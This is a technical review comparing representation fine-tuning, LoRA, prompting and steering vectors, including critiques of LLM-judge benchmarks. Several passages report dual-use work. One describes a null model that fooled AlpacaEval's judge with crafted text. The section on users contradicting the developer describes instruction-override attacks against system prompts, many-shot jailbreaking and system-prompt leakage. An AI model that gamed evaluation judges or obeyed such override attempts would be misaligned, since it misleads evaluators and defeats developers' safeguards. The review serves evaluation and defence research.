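AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge picks the longer answer 68% of the time when the two differ noticeably in length. To measure how much this matters, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible and scored them on AlpacaEval 2.0. They also developed a correction for length, which gives the scores in the right-hand column below.

| Model | Prompt | Win rate | Corrected win rate |
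|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | standard | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | standard | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | concise | 7.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | standard | 9.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | detailed | 12.8% | 22.0% |

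Switching GPT-4 Turbo from the concise prompt to the detailed one changes its uncorrected win rate by more than 40 points.

The correction fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + request)

The model term represents the tested model's quality relative to the reference. The length term is φ · tanh(ΔL/σ), where ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less and less. The request term adjusts for some requests being harder for the reference than others. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. This estimates what the win rate would be if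 both models wrote answers of equal length.

The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Chatbot Arena is a site where members of the public vote between two anonymous models. The correction also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes short answers, up 20 places. But Claude 2.1's corrected score still varies by 12 points with the prompt, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a Llama-3 8B model's corrected score between 23% and 29% by asking for different lengths.

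*ReFT* doesn't include answer lengths or scores corrected for length in its results table, so part of LoReFT's four-point lead over LoRA could come from longer answers. In the later experiment that requested answers of a given length, prompt-only DiReFT produced answers that were too long. That experiment used a different task and model, but it is a reason to check the lengths here, which would only require counting the words in the saved answers.

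### Style and correctness

Length is the easiest bias to measure, but judges have others. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a similar benchmark with 500 questions. They asked judges to score answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations are hard to interpret, because a judge that likes an answer overall may mark it up on every criterion.

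Their second experiment avoids that problem by changing the answers. They took one model's answers, made one kind of change at a time and measured how far the score fell. It fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer, by 63% when they compressed the answers and by 96% when they rewrote them in a sarcastic tone. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than the benchmark's usual judge, and one wrong fact may leave most of an answer intact. Even so, a judge that penalises brevity nearly five times as heavily as a factual error is a poor measure of correctness.

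Feuer and colleagues also compared judge scores with results on 19 tests that have known answers, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The models below are all versions of Llama-3 8B. DPO is a further training stage that makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. Its preference data came from UltraFeedback, the dataset also used for RED and LoReFT.

| Training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
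|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

The model trained on Tulu beats the one trained on Magpie on all three groups of tests, but the judge scores the Magpie model far higher. DPO then more than doubles both judge scores, but instruction following rises by less than two points, which is within the margin of error of about 3.5. RED and LoReFT trained on UltraFeedback's best answers without DPO, so the effect on them may be smaller.

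The paper's abstract claims that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures, which is too strong. In the paper's own comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of tests that have known answers. Human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated at only 0.65 and 0.68 with the same collections, so some of the mismatch comes from what people prefer rather than from the judge's failure to imitate them.

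Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the request. With text crafted to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, the null model reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the best verified real model had 57.5%. Plain text that only praised itself won less than 1% of the time, so the judge is not easy to fool by accident. There is no reason to suspect such manipulation in the ReFT experiments, but the null model, which has no trained parameters, shows that a high win rate doesn't guarantee useful answers.

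### Why a lightly tuned 7B model outranked Llama-2 Chat 13B

On AlpacaEval 1.0, Llama-2 7B with LoReFT and 1,000 training examples scored 81.91%. Llama-2 Chat 13B, which is nearly twice the size and went through Meta's full alignment process, scored 81.10%. The difference is 0.4 standard errors, so the two are effectively tied. Two other leads are too large for chance to explain. LoReFT with the full training set beats the 13B model by 2.4 standard errors, and the 1,000-example version beats Llama-2 Chat 7B by five.

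The training method doesn't explain the 7B model's win rate either, because full fine-tuning, LoRA and RED also brought it to about 81%, level with the 13B chat model. The gain must come from something these methods share, which includes the training data and the judge.

The training data were the UltraFeedback answers that GPT-4 had rated highest. *ReFT* describes the rating as a weighted score for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. So the model learned to write the kind of answer GPT-4 rates highly, and GPT-4 then judged the result. *ReFT* used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge when choosing settings, to avoid fitting them to GPT-4, but the two models come from the same developer and probably share many preferences.

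It isn't clear how much this helped. The AlpacaEval documentation warns that judges may favour models fine-tuned on the judge's own outputs, but adds that the effect on win rates was smaller than expected. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with three different judges and got the same order each time. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, compared with the 32.7% it got from GPT-4 Turbo, but still ranked Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo above itself.

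Tatsu Lab states that AlpacaEval does not evaluate safety. Meta's safety training may even have lowered its chat models' win rates, since a cautious refusal will probably lose to any reasonable attempt at an answer. But win rates do reflect some differences in ability. In Xwin's figures, Llama-2 Chat 70B scores 92.66%, well above Meta's two smaller chat models.

The comparison between LoReFT and LoRA is fairer than the comparison with Meta's models, because both methods used the same data and the same kind of judge scored their answers. A shared bias largely cancels out unless one method's answers are longer or closer to the style GPT-4 tends to rate higher.

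### Tests that check answers by rule

As an alternative to a single comparison with a reference, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) proposes having people or models rate each quality separately. IFEval avoids judgement altogether by using a program to check whether an answer meets the constraints in the instruction. Feuer and colleagues recommend IFEval for measuring instruction following. Longer or more polished answers don't score higher unless they also obey the instruction, and anyone who reruns the check gets the same result.

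Rule-based tests are narrow. Few requests are only about word count or a required format, and a dull or mistaken answer can pass every check. These tests also have sampling error, which gives Feuer and colleagues' instruction-following scores a margin of 3.5 points.

A tie between LoReFT and LoRA would therefore mean different things on the two kinds of test. On AlpacaEval 1.0, it would mean that GPT-4 prefers each model's answers to text-davinci-003's about equally often, on short and mostly simple requests. A tie on IFEval would mean that the two models obey explicit constraints equally often, whatever the quality of the rest of the answer. A developer who wants to replace LoRA with a tiny intervention needs both kinds of test, along with tests of knowledge and reasoning that have known answers.

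The existing results are mixed. RED tied with LoRA on AlpacaEval but fell behind it on GSM8K. The smallest prompt-only DiReFT came close to both LoRAs on average but clearly trailed them on IFEval. The only DiReFT version that came close to the larger LoRA on IFEval has 4.2 million trained parameters, too many to count as a tiny intervention.

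## Were LoRA and full fine-tuning given a fair chance?

LoReFT's four-point lead over LoRA on AlpacaEval comes from comparing models that two different teams trained. The ReFT team trained LoReFT but copied the scores for LoRA and full fine-tuning from the RED paper by Wu and colleagues. *ReFT* describes this policy as using "hyperparameter-tuned scores from previous works when possible". So the lead depends partly on how well the RED team trained its baselines and on how much more tuning LoReFT received.

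### How the RED team trained LoRA

According to an appendix to the RED paper, the LoRA had rank 16 and trained for three epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.0003. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the trained parameters. Full fine-tuning also ran for three epochs, at a learning rate of 0.00002, while RED ran for ten, at 0.001.

The list doesn't include which matrices the LoRA modified, but the paper describes LoRA as acting on the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in each layer's attention. At rank 16, a LoRA on those two matrices has 8,388,608 trained parameters, which matches the published count.

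The RED paper gives one value for each setting and describes no search for better ones. None of the values looks carelessly chosen, but the ReFT team meant to compare against tuned scores, and nothing in the RED paper shows that anyone tuned this LoRA baseline.

RED also had more chances at a good result because it was trained for more epochs. The RED team tested each model on TruthfulQA once per epoch and used the scores to choose a checkpoint, so they had ten checkpoints to choose from for RED but only three each for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

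RED's claim to be about as good as LoRA doesn't seem to rest on its extra epochs alone. On RoBERTa-base, the same team trained every method for an equal number of epochs, 20 or 40 depending on the task, and averaged five runs. LoRA scored 84.7 and RED 84.3.

### How the ReFT team tuned LoReFT

LoReFT had a much wider search. For instruction-following, the researchers considered four choices of prompt positions, six ranks, three sets of layers, four batch sizes (the number of examples per update), five training lengths from one to 12 epochs, two rates of dropout (randomly ignoring some values during training), and whether positions should share weights. They don't say how many of the 5,760 possible combinations they ran, though it was presumably a small fraction. They fixed the learning rate at 0.0009, which was also the best of seven rates in a separate search on arithmetic problems.

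The best LoReFT settings used the largest batch size, set of layers and number of epochs in the search, so a wider search might have improved LoReFT further.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RED | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that trained it | RED | RED | RED | ReFT |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Approximate number of updates | 1,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
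| Search for better settings | none reported | none reported | none reported | seven settings |
| Test used for selection | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |

The update counts follow from 64,000 training examples and a batch size of 128, which all four methods used.

The last row is perhaps the biggest problem for the comparison. The RED paper chose the LoRA checkpoint that did best on TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to true answers. The ReFT paper chose the LoReFT settings that did best on AlpacaEval, then ranked both models on AlpacaEval.

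*ReFT* states that its development sets, the data used for choosing settings, share no examples with its test sets. For instruction-following, however, it used AlpacaEval 1.0 both to choose settings and to make the final comparison, so the final requests had already been used in the search for settings. That search did use a different base model, training set and judge from the final run.

Those changes limit how much the overlap could have helped. If 50 settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1.2 points, about that of LoReFT's final score, the highest score would be about 2.7 points too high. In practice, the settings answered the same requests, so they would share much of their error, which would shrink this advantage. Only part of the rest would carry over to a new base model, new data and a new judge, so overfitting to the particular requests probably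 added well under 2.7 points. The search could also have found settings that suit AlpacaEval in general, for instance by producing longer answers, and that advantage would carry over more easily.

### The researchers' defence

The ReFT paper says that researchers in a considerable portion of the literature choose settings by looking at test scores. It calls for benchmarks that forbid this and give every method the same compute or time for tuning. If earlier teams tuned LoRA on the test sets, its published scores are too high and LoReFT's leads over it are, if anything, understated.

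This defence works best for commonsense questions. The researchers chose LoReFT's settings for that test using 300 held-out arithmetic problems from GSM8K, then changed only the number of epochs, from 12 to six. The commonsense test sets could not have influenced the choice. The LoRA scores, which again came from other researchers, are less certain. LoRA's HellaSwag score rises from 78.1% on LLaMA-7B to 90.5% on LLaMA-13B, while LoReFT's rises only from 93.1% to 95.1%. LoRA's large jump could mean that it was poorly trained on the 7B model.

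The researchers also anticipated the objection that LoReFT simply trained for longer. They reran it for three epochs with a batch size of 16, to match the epochs and the number of updates in the baselines:

| Test | LoReFT, original epochs | LoReFT, three epochs | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 80.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 83.3% | 83.1% | 80.5% |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 42.6% | 39.3% | 46.9% |
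| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 49.6% | 48.8% | 51.1% |

With the shorter training run, LoReFT's lead on commonsense barely changes and it still beats DoRA, so extra training doesn't explain that result. On arithmetic, the shorter run lowers LoReFT's score on the 7B model by 3.3 points, which widens its deficit to LoRA from 4.3 to 7.6 points.

*ReFT* reports no such control for instruction-following, where the mismatch was three epochs against 12. Most of LoReFT's 4.1-point lead over LoRA would disappear if the shorter run lowered LoReFT's score as much as it did on 7B arithmetic, but nearly all of the lead would remain if the drop were closer to the one on commonsense. AlpacaEval resembles arithmetic in that the model writes a long answer, but win rate and accuracy are different scales, so the comparison is only suggestive.

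Two other results suggest that training length isn't the whole explanation. RED trained for up to ten epochs and still only tied with LoRA, though selection on TruthfulQA may have picked an early checkpoint. The LoReFT trained on 1,000 examples tied with a LoRA that made about 1,500 updates. If it used the same batch size and 12 epochs, it made fewer than 100.

### The same baseline from another team

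On the GLUE classification tasks, whether LoReFT beats LoRA can depend on whose LoRA scores are used. *ReFT* makes the comparison twice, once with the RED team's scores and once with scores from the paper on VeRA, a compact variant of LoRA. Six tasks appear in both comparisons. On RoBERTa-base, LoRA averages 83.4 over those six in the RED team's runs and 86.6 in the VeRA paper. LoReFT averages 83.9 in the first comparison, half a point above LoRA, and 83.6 in the second, three points below it.

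The higher LoRA score isn't necessarily the fairer one. Much of the difference comes from RTE, a small dataset on which LoRA scores 75.3 in one set of runs and 86.6 in the other. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier LoRA work began training on RTE from a model already trained on a larger, related dataset, which they chose not to do. They also held back half of each small validation set for the final test. According to the ReFT paper, VeRA's code instead picks the best epoch and reports its score on the same data.

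LoReFT also had small advantages on GLUE. The ReFT team tuned it separately for each task, and on one task with RoBERTa-large they kept the best of three runs for each random seed because runs with the same seed gave different results. On RoBERTa-large, LoReFT and the VeRA paper's LoRA are nearly equal, at 88.0 and 87.8.

Two versions of the same baseline differed by three points, which is nearly as large as LoReFT's lead on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval comparison was better matched in one respect, because the ReFT team copied RED's method of generating answers, including its repetition penalty. But it included only one team's LoRA.

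### What researchers have learned about tuning LoRA

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, is the most thorough guide to getting good results from LoRA. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. With good settings, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

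One of those settings is which part of the model LoRA is applied to. The original LoRA paper recommended the attention matrices, and many later researchers, including the RED team, followed it. Thinking Machines got clearly better results by applying LoRA to the small per-token network in each layer. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 LoRA on attention did worse than a rank-128 LoRA on the per-token networks, although each had about 0.25 billion trained parameters. Applying LoRA to attention as well as the per-token networks brought no further gain.

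The LoRA that LoReFT beat was probably applied to the wrong set of matrices, and its parameter budget would have allowed a better choice. In Llama-2 7B, a rank-3 LoRA on every weight matrix in every layer has about 7.5 million trained parameters, fewer than the 8.4 million in the RED paper's LoRA.

The learning rate looks more reasonable. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The RED team used a rate 15 times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, which is close enough that it doesn't suggest a mistake, although the tenfold ratio is between the best rates and the RED team may not have found either. Batch size may also have handicapped LoRA. The RED team used a batch size of 128 for both methods, and in some of Thinking Machines' experiments large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever LoRA's rank.

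It's unclear from this evidence how many points a better LoRA would gain on AlpacaEval, because Thinking Machines mostly measured loss, and a lower loss doesn't translate directly into a win rate. The near-tie between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the RED paper is what Thinking Machines would predict if both models were well trained, but two equally undertrained models could also tie.

Leads over LoRA have vanished before when researchers tuned LoRA properly. Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA, usually with evidence that the variant beats the original. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods under one protocol, tuning each extensively, and plain LoRA often matched or beat the variants. The methods work best at different ranges of learning rates, so using the same rate for all of them can favour one by accident. The researchers attribute these differences to the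 curvature of the loss. They conclude that poorly chosen learning rates "give a false sense of LoRA advancements".

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how much a poorly chosen learning rate can distort a comparison. It tested eight rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. At the lowest, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K, about 11 points above plain LoRA's 52.82%. LoRA-GA starts with gradients (the signals that drive each update) about 100 times larger, so it still learns when the rate is far too low. Plain LoRA did better at higher rates, and its best score exceeded that of most variants on both GSM8K and a programming test.

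Both studies tested changes to weights, and neither included LoReFT or RED, so they don't show that LoReFT's lead is an artefact. But the RED team ran LoRA at a single learning rate and reported no search, which is the kind of baseline both studies warn about. A lead of four points is well within the range of errors they found.

### Comparisons at the same size

Better tuning would show how good LoRA can be, but not whether representation edits make better use of few trained parameters. The LoRA on AlpacaEval had 32 times as many trained parameters as LoReFT, so testing that would require a LoRA similar in size to LoReFT.

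The RED team ran something close to this on GPT-2 medium, an older and much smaller model, with a task that turns structured data into sentences. BLEU measures how much of the wording matches reference sentences:

| Method on GPT-2 medium | Trained numbers | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, usual size | 0.79 million | 67.43 |
| RED, extended to the attention layers | 0.25 million | 66.68 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.10 million | 64.51 |
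| RED | 0.05 million | 64.86 |

RED matched a LoRA with twice as many trained parameters. The RED paper says RED won on four of five measures, but the published scores are equal on one of those four. The scores in the table follow the number of trained parameters more closely than the kind of edit. LoRA's score fell by almost three points when it was made smaller, and RED's rose by almost two when it was made larger. The comparison of Llama-2 models on AlpacaEval doesn't include a small LoRA, so it can't show whether the same holds there.

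Later weight edits have used far fewer trained parameters than any LoReFT. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which extracts the main directions of each frozen weight matrix, recombines them using a mixture of fixed random matrices, and trains only the proportions of the mixture. Many weight matrices can share the same proportions, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

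Morris and colleagues searched over seven learning rates for each size and averaged three runs. The AlpacaEval baselines were not tested as carefully. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K both by reinforcement learning and by supervised training on example solutions, which is the kind of training RED and LoReFT used.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
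|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Comparing methods with the same number of trained parameters can therefore give very different results depending on how they are trained. With reinforcement learning, training 120 parameters recovered 95% of the available improvement. With supervised training, the model reached its best performance only when at least a million parameters were updated. A fair test would compare a tiny edit trained by reinforcement learning with a LoRA trained the same way, and a tie under one kind of training doesn't show that they would tie under the other.

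Even this careful study reports inconsistent baselines. The untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in the opening experiments but 88.2% in a later table, which takes its baselines from another team. Against the higher figure, training 13 parameters adds less than four points instead of 15, and the supervised models score below the untrained model. The gap between the two training methods is unaffected because the same experiment tested both.

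A small edit can also rival a much larger LoRA in an image generator. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) worked with SD3.5-M, which turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Other researchers had improved it with reinforcement learning by training a rank-32 LoRA with 18.8 million numbers. Meral and colleagues froze the original model and added 188 steering vectors, 288,768 numbers in all, which stay the same for every prompt.

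The researchers first fitted the vectors to imitate the outputs of the LoRA-tuned models. The vectors recovered 94.4% of LoRA's gain in rendering requested text and 90.8% of its gain on PickScore, a learned measure of which images people prefer. When the researchers trained the vectors by reinforcement learning instead, the figures rose to 104.6% and 103.6%. As with TinyLoRA, the vectors did better when they learned from rewards than from examples, although imitating a tuned model is a different task from imitating written solutions.

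The vectors' slight lead over LoRA is weak evidence that they are better. The LoRAs were checkpoints their makers had already released, while Meral and colleagues could use validation data to choose the best checkpoint of their own vectors. Most of the 65-fold difference in size comes from the choice of rank. At rank 1, the same LoRA would have about 590,000 trained parameters, only twice as many as the vectors.

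A rank-1 LoRA would also be a more informative comparison than the rank-32 one. Meral and colleagues note that it adds a fixed direction, as a steering vector does, but with a strength that depends on the input. If it did no better than the vectors under the same training, that would be good evidence that reaching these rewards doesn't require an edit that varies with the input. The rank-32 comparison shows that a small number of trained parameters is enough to reach the rewards, which may be just as true when those parameters change the weights.

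## Do these interventions beat a well-written prompt?

TinyLoRA improved a 7B model with 13 trained parameters, but a prompt needs no trained parameters. If written instructions change a model's behaviour as well as a trained edit does, the edit's small size is not much of an achievement. The AlpacaEval comparisons from 2024 don't show whether trained edits beat a good prompt, because they did not include Llama-2 7B with a carefully written one.

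*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with these interventions on a narrower task, getting a model to bring a given concept into its answers. On average, prompting beat every tested method that edits weights or representations. All seven people who wrote *ReFT* also worked on *AxBench*, so the result went against one of their own methods.

### How AxBench scores an answer

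The concepts come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break hidden representations down into a large dictionary of directions, called features, only a few of which are active for any one token. The features have no preset meanings, so a language model later reads the text that activates each one and writes a label, such as "layout attributes in a UI design context". AxBench has four lists of 500 such labels, two for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B and two for Gemma-2 9B, each from a different layer.

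For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that include it, and the model under test generated 72 ordinary answers for contrast. The trained methods learn from both sets. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini wrote an instruction to mention the concept even where it seems out of place, and sometimes included examples. The researchers put this prompt before each request.

Every method then answered ten AlpacaEval requests per concept, in up to 128 tokens. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths, kept the one that did best on five of the requests and reported the score on the other five. GPT-4o mini graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept (c), whether it relates to the request (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

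score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three grades is 0, the score is 0.

One of the paper's examples pairs the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" with a request to explain natural selection. With a steering prompt, Gemma-2 9B compared natural selection to an artist chiselling a sculpture to reveal its beauty. The grades were 1 for concept, 2 for the request and 2 for fluency, and the score was their harmonic mean, 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. One steering method, at a weak setting, produced a comparison with children in a playground. The judge found no trace of the concept and gave grades of 0, 2 and 1, so the score was 0, although the ordinary average of those grades is 1.

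The scoring is harsh to avoid rewarding models that ignore the concept. Under an ordinary average, a model that ignored the concept but answered well would get (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.33, which is higher than most steering methods would be likely to score.

An answer with no zeros among its individual scores gets at least 1 overall, so a method that averages 0.165 must have scored 0 overall on at least 83% of its answers.

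### What AxBench found

| Method | Gemma-2 2B, layer-10 concepts | Gemma-2 9B, layer-20 concepts | Average of all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | not run | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

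The paper introduces ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect a concept in text and to add that concept to answers. The researchers ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts per list and only on the smaller model, so its average is not comparable with the others.

On the 2B model, LoReFT and prompting are level. On the 9B model, prompting is 0.3 ahead. Its score is more than half again as high as on the 2B model, while LoReFT's is barely different and LoRA's is slightly lower. A better model makes better use of written instructions. Both models are small and date from 2024, so prompting would probably have a larger advantage on a current system.

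LoReFT's lead over LoRA is stronger evidence here than on AlpacaEval because one team trained and tuned both methods. Both also acted on four layers, so they have about the same number of trained parameters at equal rank. But the LoRA changed only one attention matrix in each layer, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA performs worse when applied only to attention.

The steering vectors were at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for ReFT-r1 and plain trained vectors by how well they detected concepts, not by how well they steered. The plain vectors, trained at a fixed strength, averaged 0.026, the lowest score in the benchmark. The researchers did not favor prompting either, since they used one machine-written prompt per concept and did not search for a better one.

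### A better way to train the vectors

Four months later, several of the same researchers returned with a method for closing the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced RePS, which trains an intervention on pairs of answers to the same request. One answer in each pair, yᶜ, contains the concept and the other, y, doesn't. With the vector v added to the hidden representations, training tries to raise

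Δ = (β/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ) − (1/|y|) log p(y)

Here |y| is the length of the answer in tokens, so the formula compares average log-probabilities per token. The factor β is at least 1 and grows when the unedited model assigns the concept answer a low probability, which puts more weight on making that answer probable.

A second term does the reverse by removing the component of h along v and training the model to prefer the ordinary answer when that component is gone. The same vector is therefore trained to add the concept when it is added and to suppress the concept when it is removed.

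An earlier preference method, BiPO, measured every change relative to the unedited model. This discourages answers that the unedited model would rarely give, such as an explanation of Python code that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. BiPO's vectors scored about 0.2 on Gemma-2, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for RePS.

The tuning was more careful this time, with 72 trial runs for each combination of method and objective on Gemma-2 and 168 on the newer Gemma-3. The table shows overall scores, using the better of the two layers for the Gemma-2 vectors. "Ordinary" training makes the concept answers more probable without using pairs.

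| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, ordinary training | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

The abstract claims that RePS "substantially narrows the gap with prompting". This is fair for Gemma-2 9B, where the RePS vector trails prompting by 0.183, compared with 0.445 for ReFT-r1, AxBench's best single-direction method. But ordinary training with sampled steering factors already achieves about 60% of that improvement. On the Gemma-3 models, the RePS objective itself adds only 0.01 and 0.04, and prompting stays more than 0.25 ahead.

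The RePS vector beat prompting in one of the six combinations of model and concept list, on the smallest model. Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors later slightly outperformed prompting on Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-32B, though not on Gemma-2 9B, so prompting does not always do better.

LoReFT's results on Gemma-3 are a reason for caution in extrapolating from the 2024 results. LoReFT beats LoRA on Gemma-2 9B but falls behind it on Gemma-3 12B and does far worse on Gemma-3 27B, where it scored just 0.129 with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest that a longer search for settings might help. Even if it did, LoReFT would need more than 168 trial runs to work on a larger model, so training few parameters would not make it easy to tune. A single vector with far fewer trained parameters did well under the same tuning budget.

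### When the user wants the opposite

One weakness of prompting as a safeguard is that a user can tell the model to ignore the developer's instructions, which usually sit in a system prompt, the text placed before the conversation. A vector added inside the model is not part of the conversation, so it isn't text that a user can tell the model to ignore.

Wu and colleagues tested this by using the vectors to keep a concept out of the answers instead of adding it. They applied the vectors with a negative factor and reversed the concept grade by replacing c with 2 − c. In the first test, they rewrote ordinary requests to invite the unwanted concept. In the second, the user told the model to disregard the system prompt. The second test used 20 simple rules like those in IFEval, and a program checked whether each answer complied.

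| Test and defence | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting requests: system prompt | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Inviting requests: RePS vector | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Explicit override: system prompt before the request | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Explicit override: system prompt after the request | 0.320 | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Explicit override: RePS vector | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

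The system prompt works better than the vector on every model when the user invites the concept. But if the user contradicts the developer's instructions, the vector works much better, and the system prompt's score drops as the models get larger. The researchers attribute this to models that are good at following instructions also obeying the user's instruction to ignore earlier ones.

This is the best evidence in the section for preferring a representation edit to a prompt, but three details weaken it. First, the vector's advantage on Gemma-2 9B depends on the layer. At layer 31, the RePS vector scored 0.518, slightly below the system prompt. Second, the attack told the model to disregard its system prompt, which is a poor way to defeat a vector. A user who knew about the vector might try another attack, such as asking for the forbidden content under a different description. Third, the researchers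 tested suppression only with vectors, so the results don't show whether LoReFT or LoRA would resist the attack equally well.

A second attack, many-shot jailbreaking, gave a different ranking. In this attack, the user fills the prompt with examples of the model breaking its rules. Gemma-3 12B resisted this much better with the vector than with a system prompt placed before the request, but about as well with a system prompt placed after it, the position that did worst against a direct override. Models with the system prompt in that later position also tended to reveal its contents.

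### The defence of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders did worst on AxBench, and their supporters have argued that the benchmark used the wrong features. This argument has some merit, because a feature can be active when a model reads about a subject without making the model write about it, and its label describes only the text that activates it. Wu and colleagues themselves attribute part of the poor result to shallow automatic labels.

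In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed a quick check that measures how much more probable a feature's associated words become when the feature is turned up strongly on a neutral phrase. Keeping only features that pass a threshold on this "output score" gave averages of 0.546 and 0.470 on the two Gemma-2 9B lists, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 AxBench had reported.

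Much of that increase has nothing to do with better steering. Without any filter, the same researchers got 0.293 and 0.387, so on the second list most of the gain came before any filtering. They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also averaged each grade over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a feature produces two answers that fully express the concept but ignore the request, and three that answer the request without the concept, all of them fluent. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer separately, so every answer gets 0. Averaging first gives 0.8 for concept, 1.2 for the request and 2 for fluency, and their harmonic mean is 1.16.

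When the filter discards a feature, it also discards the concept, whereas prompting was tested on every concept on the list. In a sample drawn from all layers, a threshold ten times more lenient than the one used for the 0.546 result removed about 60% of features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and replaced the features' labels with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with words such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity in a post predicts each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 uses and features with a low output score, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs from each forum. On several forums, steering Gemma-2 9B with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA.

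The subtitle states that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts. Nobody trained a LoRA on the new ones, which are probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. "Baseball", for example, is a clearer request than "statements about the nature and condition of entities", one of AxBench's originals. Prompting stayed ahead on the new concepts.

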